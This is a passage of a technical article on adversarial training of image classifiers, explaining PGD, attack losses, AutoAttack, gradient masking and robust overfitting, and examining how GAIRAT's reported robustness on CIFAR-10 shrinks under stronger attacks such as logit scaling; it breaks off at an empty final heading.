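# Instance-reweighted adversarial training and its failure under stronger attacks

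## Adversarial training and how robust accuracy is measured

Adversarial training makes image classifiers, here neural networks that assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, more resistant to small, deliberate changes in their input. It trains the network on images that an attack has altered to increase the network's current error, rather than on clean images. Instance-reweighted adversarial training, a family of variants from about 2020 onwards, also multiplies each image's loss (the number that measures how badly the network did on it) by an individual weight before averaging. Images near the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another, get larger weights. These variants scored very well against the standard attack of the time, but most of the gain vanished under other attacks.

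An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person would still read it the same way, but the network gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation among the driving tasks vulnerable to such inputs. Research on defences mostly uses simpler settings, such as CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the attacker may change each of these 3,072 values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The set of permitted images is usually called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, because the ℓ∞ distance between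 two images is the largest difference in any single value.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack, so it depends on which attack is used.

### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with an attacker inside it:

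$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ is the network's parameters, x an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that minimize the expected value of that worst-case loss. In practice, training replaces the expectation with an average that weights every training image equally. Reweighting methods change these weights.

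Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One update reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The sign of the gradient for each colour value shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only this sign. At each step it moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, or leaves the value unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. For example, suppose a colour value is 100 in the clean image and may range from 92 to 108, a random start puts it at 103, and α is 2. If the gradient is positive at every step, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection changes to 108.

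Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with step size 2. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 50.0% after the same seven-step attack and 45.8% after twenty steps. The twenty-step version, PGD-20, became a common benchmark. Later papers, including GAIRAT's, also report PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starts.

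The justification for training on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data is Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, under which the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, because the loss is not continuously differentiable and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

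They went further and conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that uses only gradients. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. But this evidence covered only the value of the cross-entropy loss, on networks they had trained themselves, and both restrictions weaken the support for the conjecture.

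### Three losses an attack can use

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and cross-entropy (CE) is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$$

Standard PGD raises cross-entropy. That is a detour, since what the attacker needs is for some wrong class to overtake the correct one, and cross-entropy can rise without that happening. The logit margin, meaning the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, measures the thing directly. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner listed seven candidate objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and the logit difference among them became the C&W loss. For an attacker content with any wrong answer it is simply the margin with its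 sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i\ne y} z_i$$

The C&W loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It uses logits rather than probabilities, which affects how often the attack succeeds. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) ran the C&W attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks with no limit on the size of the change to the image, so a competent attack should always succeed. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the logit objective, but only 88.62% of the time on one network and 93.41% on the other with an objective on the softmax output or the cross-entropy.

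The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It divides the margin by another difference of logits, the largest minus the third largest:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where π₁ and π₃ mark the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. For a correctly classified image DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it turns positive once the network errs. The point of the division shows up in a small example. Suppose a network has three classes, the picture shows a cat, and the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Now multiply all three by a constant.

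| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | C&W loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.367 | 1.002 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | −10 | −0.5 |

The network predicts "cat" in every row, and the three versions are identical as classifiers because the constant doesn't change the predicted class of any image. Cross-entropy nevertheless differs by a factor of more than 20,000 between the top and bottom rows, and near the bottom its gradient can round to zero in finite-precision arithmetic, a weakness relevant to GAIRAT. The C&W loss grows with the constant but keeps its sign, while DLR stays the same.

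For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the choice of loss made little difference: 30 steps on the C&W loss left 46.8% accuracy, against 45.8% for PGD-20 with cross-entropy. It mattered more on other networks. Croce and Hein ran the same attack algorithm with each loss on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and the average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with C&W and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the C&W loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

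### AutoAttack and the upper bound

Croce and Hein blamed poor evaluations partly on the loss, partly on PGD's fixed step size and partly on researchers' habit of relying on PGD alone. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- APGD-CE, a PGD variant that raises cross-entropy for 100 steps. It starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
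- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same algorithm with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one chosen wrong class. It runs against nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the network's answer, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients.

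Targeting each wrong class separately can change measured robust accuracy as much as the choice of attack loss. One CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 had 48.41% robust accuracy under untargeted APGD-DLR and 35.93% under the targeted version.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it, because a single permitted change that fools the network shows that it is not robust on that image. Different attacks succeed on different images, so accuracy under AutoAttack can be lower than under any single attack. For one 2019 defence, the four attacks individually left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of the test images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 29.35%. FAB, the strongest single attack here, failed on 184 images that at least one of the others broke. The defence's robust accuracy was originally reported as 58.6%, close to the 59.09% left by the cross-entropy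 attack alone.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Additional attack effort can therefore only lower the figure. Mądry and colleagues' results show this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the usual bound is a much larger 0.3. PGD with 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy, 100 steps left 91.8%, and 100 steps with 20 restarts left 89.3%. AutoAttack later left 88.50% on an MNIST model from the same group.

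The gap between this upper bound and the true robust accuracy is usually unknown, but for one MNIST model it is at most 0.64 percentage points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. The model's training method makes it possible to prove that at least 93.32% of test images have no adversarial example within the perturbation limit, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for all but 93.96%. The model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. Large CIFAR-10 networks rarely have a useful certificate of this kind, so usually only the upper bound is available for them.

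Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

### Gradient masking

An upper bound on robust accuracy can be loose because the attack was weak or because the network lacks gradients that gradient-based attacks can use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term gradient masking, taken from earlier work, for a defence that lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient does not lead to them. The paper reserves "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable,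 for instance because they include a step that has no derivative. Masking can also arise unintentionally during training.

Athalye and colleagues describe five symptoms of gradient masking, each of which would be impossible, or at least very odd, if the gradient attack were working properly. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's internals, beat white-box attacks, which have full access to them. An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails to reach 100% success, although replacing the whole image can fool any classifier. Random sampling inside the permitted ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. Increasing the bound does not raise the success rate. They warn that the list may not cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of these symptoms may still be masking gradients.

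The black-box symptom is easy to spot in AutoAttack's output because one of its attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradients. One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested has 79.28% clean accuracy. FAB left it unchanged, APGD-CE reduced it to 39.99%, and targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 32.34%. Square Attack, which searches at random, reduced it to 20.44%. The published robust accuracy was 52.4%.

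Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two exceptions. Athalye and colleagues based this finding on experiments with that method, including the original paper's own checks for symptoms of obfuscated gradients, so it does not automatically apply to a variant that changes the training loss. They also point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while one working attack is enough to refute a defence.

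### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, however long they train, but adversarially trained classifiers can lose robust accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each training update), then dropped to 48.6% by the end, even as the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, further training of public models with a bound of 4/255 reduced robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

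Papers on adversarial training therefore often report robust accuracy at two checkpoints. The best checkpoint is the copy of the network saved at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the highest robust accuracy, and the last checkpoint is the network at the end of training. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can show an improvement that isn't real. Rice and colleagues showed how much of the literature this affected. The paper introducing TRADES, a 2019 variant that trades clean accuracy against robustness, reported 56.6% under PGD-20 and presented this as a clear advance. Plain adversarial training with the same architecture and attack, but stopped at its best epoch, reached 57.7%. Weight penalties and data augmentation, the usual remedies for overfitting, did no better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping gave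 a significant improvement.

Choosing the best epoch on the test set leaks test information into model selection, though the effect appears small. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point on 1,000 held-out training images and got 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the epoch that was best on the test set. A less obvious problem is that the choice of checkpoint depends on the attack used to evaluate it. If that attack is weak against the network, selection will tend to favour the epochs at which the attack fails most.

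This kind of overfitting is not mathematically inevitable. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that classifiers exist with almost no adversarial training error and good robustness on new data, provided that the classes are well separated and the perturbations suitably limited. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show whether ordinary training would find them.

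*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT and listed relief from robust overfitting among its main benefits. The paper's CIFAR-10 results on a large network allow a rough check of that claim. Under PGD-20, robust accuracy fell 5.23 points between the best and last checkpoints with standard adversarial training and 4.05 points with GAIRAT, a modest improvement. Under PGD+, the drops were 5.20 and 5.29 points, so GAIRAT overfitted about as much as standard adversarial training on that attack, although its accuracy was higher at both checkpoints.

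## GAIRAT: weighting by the number of attack steps

Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues based GAIRAT on an explanation of robust overfitting. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, an oral presentation at ICLR 2021, they argue that even very large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked training image, and that adversarial training spends much of that capacity on images that PGD can no longer make the network misclassify. GAIRAT therefore gives each image's loss a weight that depends on how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify it.

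### The case for unequal weights

Capacity here means how much training data a network can fit. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, has more than enough capacity to fit the clean CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on attacked images for 100 epochs, and the networks generally failed to reach zero error on those images. Adding many more parameters lowered the error only slightly, while widening the perturbation bound raised it a lot. At 16/255, twice the usual bound, ResNet-18 had difficulty fitting even the clean versions of its training images.

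The GAIRAT paper attributes the difficulty of fitting adversarial data to the size of the task, since the network has to give the same answer throughout the ball around each image. It gives the volume of this ball as (1 + ε) raised to the number of colour values, which for CIFAR-10 is 3,072, making the volume about 5 × 10⁴⁰. The formula is hard to take literally, because a cube with sides of length 2ε = 0.062 has a volume of 0.062 to the power 3,072, a tiny fraction of the space of possible images. The training-error measurements are better evidence, but after only 100 epochs they don't show whether the network was too small or needed longer training.

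The rest of the argument concerns which images use up the network's capacity. Zhang and colleagues call an image attackable if PGD fools the network on it within a few steps, and guarded if PGD needs many steps or fails. They counted the steps for all 50,000 training images at every epoch of standard adversarial training with ResNet-18. The number of guarded images grew during training and jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01. They argue that from then on, the network classifies a large share of the images correctly even after the attack. In their account, training on these images mostly reinforces what the network already does, and the few attackable images have little influence on the update, which leads to robust overfitting. They also measured how steeply the loss on attacked test images changes with the input. This steepness jumped at both learning-rate cuts,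 which they read as a sign that the decision boundary was becoming more contorted around those images.

One of the paper's own results does not fit the capacity part of this explanation well. A small network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers overfitted less than ResNet-18, although a shortage of capacity should hurt the smaller network more. The result fits better with the growth in guarded images, because a weaker network probably makes fewer images safe.

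Weighting by step count also requires that attackable images lie near the decision boundary. To check this, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training images from each class, computed their ten logits with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, reduced these to two dimensions and coloured each point by its step count. The attackable images generally lay close to where two classes meet, and the guarded ones lay further away. Some pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, overlapped more than others, such as cats and ships. The plots support the link only indirectly, because they show distances between the network's outputs, whereas the perturbation bound limits the distance between images.

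### Earlier weighting methods and the blocking effect

Machine learning has long given extra influence to borderline examples. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat surface, and Hearst's *Support vector machines* defines the optimal surface as the one with the largest margin between the classes. Only the training points closest to this surface, the support vectors, determine its position. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire formulated in 1995, trains a series of simple classifiers and gives more weight in each round to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong.

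A closer relative comes from object detection. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, worked with detectors that examine roughly 100,000 candidate locations in a picture, only a few of which contain an object. Each empty location is easy and adds only a small loss, but together these small losses can swamp the rare informative ones. Zhang and colleagues make the same complaint about guarded images. Lin and colleagues multiplied the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the correct class rises:

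$$\mathrm{FL} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

They found that γ = 2 worked best. With this setting, the loss at a location is 1/100 of its cross-entropy when p = 0.9 and about 1/1000 when p ≈ 0.968, but at least 1/4 when p is 0.5 or lower.

Cross-entropy gives more weight to hard examples even without such a factor. In ordinary training, an image with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and an image with p = 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so the harder image contributes about 69 times as much to the total. Zhang and colleagues claim that adversarial training weakens this weighting, which they call the blocking effect. Because the network trains on high-loss versions of each image, it learns to prevent them from arising. The loss then becomes a poorer guide to which images matter for the decision boundary, so the weights must be based on something else.

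They support this claim by reasoning, without an experiment that isolates the effect. The effect can only be partial. When a network misclassifies an attacked image, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.69. The loss therefore still distinguishes many of the important images. GAIRAT's weights multiply the loss, so they add to whatever emphasis the loss still puts on those images.

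GAIRAT differs from AdaBoost and focal loss mainly in how it measures difficulty. They use the classifier's error or confidence on the example, whereas GAIRAT uses the number of attack steps the clean image withstands.

### From step count to weight

GAIRAT gets the step count from the same PGD run that produces the training images. For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Start from the clean image x, with the geometry value κ set to 0.
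2. If the network classifies the current image correctly, add 1 to κ. Then take one PGD step. Repeat this K times, usually ten.
3. Turn κ into a weight w.
4. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
5. Update the network's parameters on the weighted sum of the losses, using the images from the last PGD step.

Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a cat correctly before the attack and after one and two PGD steps, but classifies it as a dog from the third step on. The count goes up three times, so κ = 3. An image that the network misclassifies before any attack normally has κ = 0. Counting adds almost no computation to training, because PGD already computes the network's output at every step.

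*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), which proposes a successor method, describes κ as the least number of steps PGD needs to attack the clean image successfully, and Zhang and colleagues describe it in nearly the same words. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm differs slightly from this definition, because it resumes counting if the network returns to the correct answer and does not check the image after the final step. With K = 10, κ = 10 therefore includes both images on which PGD fools the network only at the tenth step and images on which it fails.

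Zhang and colleagues treat κ times the step size α as an approximate distance to the decision boundary. In their main experiments, α is 0.007 and the perturbation bound is 0.031, so a colour value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the bound on the fifth step. Larger counts therefore can't be distances in the ordinary sense. This is one reason to look for a different measure, such as the one the later method MAIL computes from softmax probabilities.

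The weight function is

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so w lies between 0 and 1 and falls as κ grows. The setting λ shifts the curve. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the expression inside tanh reduces to 5 − κ. The weight is 0.99995 at κ = 0, 0.88 at κ = 4, 0.5 at κ = 5, 0.12 at κ = 6 and 0.000045 at κ = 10. Most of the change happens within about two steps of κ = 5, so the weight is close to 0 or 1 at most values of κ.

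Take a batch of ten images, of which two have κ = 0, two have κ = 5 and six have κ = 10:

| Images | κ | Weight w | Weight per image after normalising | Combined share in GAIRAT | Combined share in standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.333 | 66.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 33.3% | 20% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000015 | 0.009% | 60% |

The six guarded images contribute almost nothing to the update. An image at κ = 0 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an image at κ = 10, while the focal loss factor is only 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.9. The remaining images are also weighted unevenly, so the update is about as noisy as an average over 3.6 equally weighted images.

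Because of the normalisation, an image's weight depends on the rest of its batch. If nine images had κ = 10 and one had κ = 5, that one image would receive 99.9% of the weight. If all ten had κ = 10, each would receive a tenth, as in standard adversarial training. The weight does not take the network's confidence into account, so an image that the network classifies by a wide margin after every step gets the same weight as one that it only just gets right, since both have κ = 10. GAIRAT recomputes κ every time an image comes up, so a down-weighted image regains its weight if PGD starts to succeed on it again, but not if only some other attack would succeed.

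GAIRAT sets all weights to 1 during an initial burn-in period, because an untrained network has no meaningful decision boundary to measure distance from. In the main experiments, burn-in ended when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 30 of 100 for ResNet-18 and epoch 60 of 120 for the large network below. Rice and colleagues had found that robust overfitting begins shortly after this drop.

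Zhang and colleagues chose the weight function by trial and say that finding the optimal one remains an open question. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* criticizes reweighting methods more broadly for relying on heuristics or geometric interpretations without rigorous theoretical justification.

### Accuracy against PGD

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet called WRN-32-10, which has 32 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10. They used ten PGD steps in training, λ = 0 and a burn-in of 60 epochs, and ran every method with five random seeds. Besides standard adversarial training (AT), they tested friendly adversarial training (FAT), which Zhang and several of the same colleagues had introduced in 2020. FAT stops PGD as soon as the network makes a mistake, or a set number of steps τ later, so it trains on milder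 attacked images. GAIR-FAT adds GAIRAT's weights to FAT. These are the median accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | best | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| FAT | best | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |
| GAIRAT | best | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| GAIR-FAT | best | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 |
| AT | last | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| FAT | last | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 |
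| GAIRAT | last | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| GAIR-FAT | last | 88.44 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.85 points over standard adversarial training under PGD-20 and lost 1.17 points of clean accuracy. The standard deviation of GAIRAT's PGD-20 accuracy over the five runs was 0.54 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain shrinks under PGD+, which needs more computation. For standard adversarial training, accuracy is only about 0.7 points lower under PGD+ than under PGD-20, but for GAIRAT it is 2.20 points lower at the best checkpoint and 3.44 at the last. GAIRAT's lead at the last checkpoint therefore falls from 7.03 points to 4.24.

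At the best checkpoint, GAIR-FAT was 1.67 points more accurate than standard adversarial training on clean images and 4.25 points more accurate on images attacked with PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may be avoidable. At the last checkpoint, however, the gain in robustness under PGD+ was only 1.43 points.

They chose the best checkpoint saved between epochs 59 and 100 by its PGD-20 accuracy on the test images. PGD+ would have taken 200 steps per image for each checkpoint, compared with 20 for PGD-20. Standard adversarial training peaked at epoch 60 or 61, right after the learning rate fell, and GAIRAT peaked at epoch 90 or 92.

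FAT's best checkpoint is 4.45 points better than its last under PGD-20, but only 0.34 points better under PGD+. So checkpoint selection for FAT mostly picked epochs at which PGD-20 worked badly, and the networks at those epochs were hardly more robust than the last one.

The benefit of adding GAIRAT's weights to FAT also depends on FAT's settings. In separate experiments with ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues raised τ from 0 to 6 during training, while the original FAT work had stopped at 2. With smaller values of τ, FAT did not overfit, and adding GAIRAT's weights neither helped nor hurt. They explain that the number of guarded images grows slowly when τ is small. This supports their account of overfitting but limits the value of GAIR-FAT, since the weights helped only when the choice of τ allowed overfitting.

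### GAIR-TRADES and GAIR-MART

The TRADES loss has separate terms for clean accuracy and robustness. Cross-entropy on the clean image rewards correct answers. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, penalises the network for giving different outputs on the clean image x and the attacked image x̃. GAIR-TRADES puts the weight on the clean-image term only:

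$$\tilde w\;\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x),f(x)\big)$$

Here w̃ is the normalised weight and β, set to 6, controls the emphasis on robustness. Zhang and colleagues put the weight there because TRADES creates its attacked images by raising the KL term, which does not use the label, so information about the correct answer comes only from the clean image. GAIR-TRADES counts κ along this attack, using the label only to check whether the network still classifies the image correctly.

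They tested it on a slightly deeper network, WRN-34-10, with λ = −1 and a burn-in of 75 epochs out of 100. The accuracies are again medians of five runs, in per cent:

| Method | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | best | 84.88 | 56.43 | 54.33 |
| GAIR-TRADES | best | 86.99 | 63.32 | 56.77 |
| TRADES | last | 85.66 | 53.31 | 50.11 |
| GAIR-TRADES | last | 86.86 | 60.65 | 52.70 |

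The robust accuracy of the best GAIR-TRADES checkpoint falls from 63.32% under PGD-20 to 56.77% under PGD+, a drop of 6.55 points, while plain TRADES drops 2.10. The lead of GAIR-TRADES over TRADES shrinks from 6.89 points to 2.44 at the best checkpoint and from 7.34 to 2.59 at the last. A somewhat stronger attack with the same kind of loss removes nearly two thirds of the improvement at both checkpoints.

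The large improvement under PGD-20 is odd, because the weights do not change the KL term, which TRADES relies on for its robustness. The results do not show which feature of PGD+ caused the difference. Besides its extra steps and random starts, PGD+ has a larger step size, 0.01 compared with 0.003 in this PGD-20 test. The PGD-20 test on WRN-32-10 used a step size of about 0.008, so the PGD-20 figures in the two tables come from different versions of the attack.

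Zhang and colleagues also applied their weights to MART, a 2020 method that already weights its KL term by the network's confidence. GAIR-MART, which multiplies MART's cross-entropy on attacked images by the GAIRAT weight, did better than MART under PGD-20. Putting the GAIRAT weight on the KL term instead made little difference. In GAIRAT, GAIR-TRADES and GAIR-MART, the gain under PGD-20 came from reweighting a cross-entropy term, and cross-entropy is also the loss that PGD-20 raises.

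### Varying the weights and the burn-in period

Zhang and colleagues compared the tanh function with two gentler ones on ResNet-18. One is linear, w = 1 − κ/(K + 1). The other replaces (1 + tanh(·))/2 with the sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), applied to the same expression. Since (1 + tanh u)/2 equals σ(2u), the tanh function is the sigmoid one with twice the slope when λ = 0. The table gives the weights for K = 10, and its last row gives the combined share of the six guarded images in the batch of ten above.

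| κ | tanh, λ = 0 | tanh, λ = −1 | Sigmoid, λ = 0 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000061 | 0.0067 | 0.091 |
| Share of the six images at κ = 10 | 0.009% | 0.0016% | 1.3% | 15% |

All three functions reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount, and the tanh function gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues then varied λ within the tanh function. Smaller values lowered the weight of guarded images further and raised PGD-20 accuracy, but reduced clean accuracy more. Larger values did the reverse, and as λ goes to infinity all the weights become equal, which is standard adversarial training. Every value they tried gave higher PGD-20 accuracy than standard adversarial training.

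The length of the burn-in period had a similar effect. A shorter burn-in markedly improved PGD-20 accuracy but slightly reduced clean accuracy, while a longer one improved PGD-20 accuracy only slightly and did not reduce clean accuracy.

All these comparisons used PGD-20, and judged by that attack alone, they favor ignoring guarded images as early and as completely as the loss of clean accuracy allows. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the same appendix that under the C&W attack, the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training fell to around 40%.

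GAIRAT had lower PGD-20 error than standard adversarial training under four different learning-rate schedules, on a 13-layer VGG network, on the small network with six convolutional layers, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, GAIRAT also reduced the loss of clean test accuracy that standard adversarial training showed late in training. In the ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT made more errors than standard adversarial training on the attacked training images and fewer on the attacked test images. Less overfitting would produce that pattern, but so would weights that give most training images little influence while making PGD less effective at test time.

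### The test with 10 to 100 steps

Zhang and colleagues checked whether a longer attack would find more errors. For each method, they randomly picked one best and one last checkpoint from the five runs and attacked them with PGD of 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps. They report that the attacks converged as the number of steps grew, and present this as evidence that their robust accuracies are reliable.

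The step size in this test was 2.5ε/100, or about 0.0008, whatever the number of steps. This follows advice from Mądry and colleagues, and it lets the 100-step attack reach the edge of the ball from any starting point and still move along it. Crossing the ball from one side to the other takes 80 steps. The 10-step attack can change a colour value by only a quarter of ε, and the 20-step attack by half. Because the short attacks are limited in this way, the comparison between 80 and 100 steps provides most of the evidence for convergence.

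Convergence along one path is also limited evidence, because all six attacks raise cross-entropy. It can show that more steps on this loss don't strengthen the attack, but not that an attack with a different loss or starting point would fail. PGD+ had already lowered GAIRAT's accuracy in the same experiments. If cross-entropy's gradients are nearly useless on a network, an attack with 100 small steps will converge just as one with 20 does.

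Zhang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that GAIRAT resists some existing attacks better than others. They report AutoAttack results only for GAIR-RST, a variant trained with 500,000 additional images and partly on C&W examples. In March 2021, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reported that a GAIRAT network's accuracy fell from 55% to 44% when PGD multiplied the logits by a constant before computing the loss.

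## The logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT

Dorjan Hitaj and three colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome changed one step of PGD to attack GAIRAT. Their technical report, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, calls the result a logit scaling attack. Before the softmax, it multiplies all ten logits by a positive constant α:

$$p_i^{(\alpha)} = \frac{e^{\alpha z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

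PGD then increases the cross-entropy computed from these probabilities. With α = 1 this is ordinary PGD. Smaller values make the ten probabilities more equal, and larger values push the top class's probability towards 1. α affects only the search for an adversarial image, because it doesn't change which class the network picks for a given image.

### The experiment

Hitaj and colleagues used the public GAIRAT code to retrain a WRN-32-10 on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, to remove the effect of extra training data. They attacked it with PGD-20 and PGD+, using the GAIRAT paper's perturbation bound of 0.031. PGD-20 took steps of a quarter of the bound from one random start. PGD+ used the GAIRAT paper's settings, and an image counted as robust only if none of the attack's 200 steps changed the network's prediction. They ran both attacks with values of α from 0.01 to 100, and repeated the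 tests on an AT network and a FAT network.

GAIRAT's accuracy was lowest at α = 10 under both attacks. The other two networks were weakest at α = 1. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Method | PGD-20, as reported | PGD+, as reported | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 46.73 | 46.08 | 52.61 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 45.80 | 68.63 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 50.32 | 43.89 | 43.27 |

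At α = 10, GAIRAT loses 9.87 points of accuracy under PGD-20 and 7.05 under PGD+. The extra steps and restarts of PGD+ also matter much less: they lower accuracy by 3.44 points more than PGD-20 in the GAIRAT paper's own figures, but by only 0.62 more at α = 10. Hitaj and colleagues report that without logit scaling, even 200 very small PGD steps barely lower GAIRAT's accuracy. Ordinary PGD was evidently moving in an unhelpful direction on this network, so taking more steps did little to strengthen the attack.

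### Problems with the comparison

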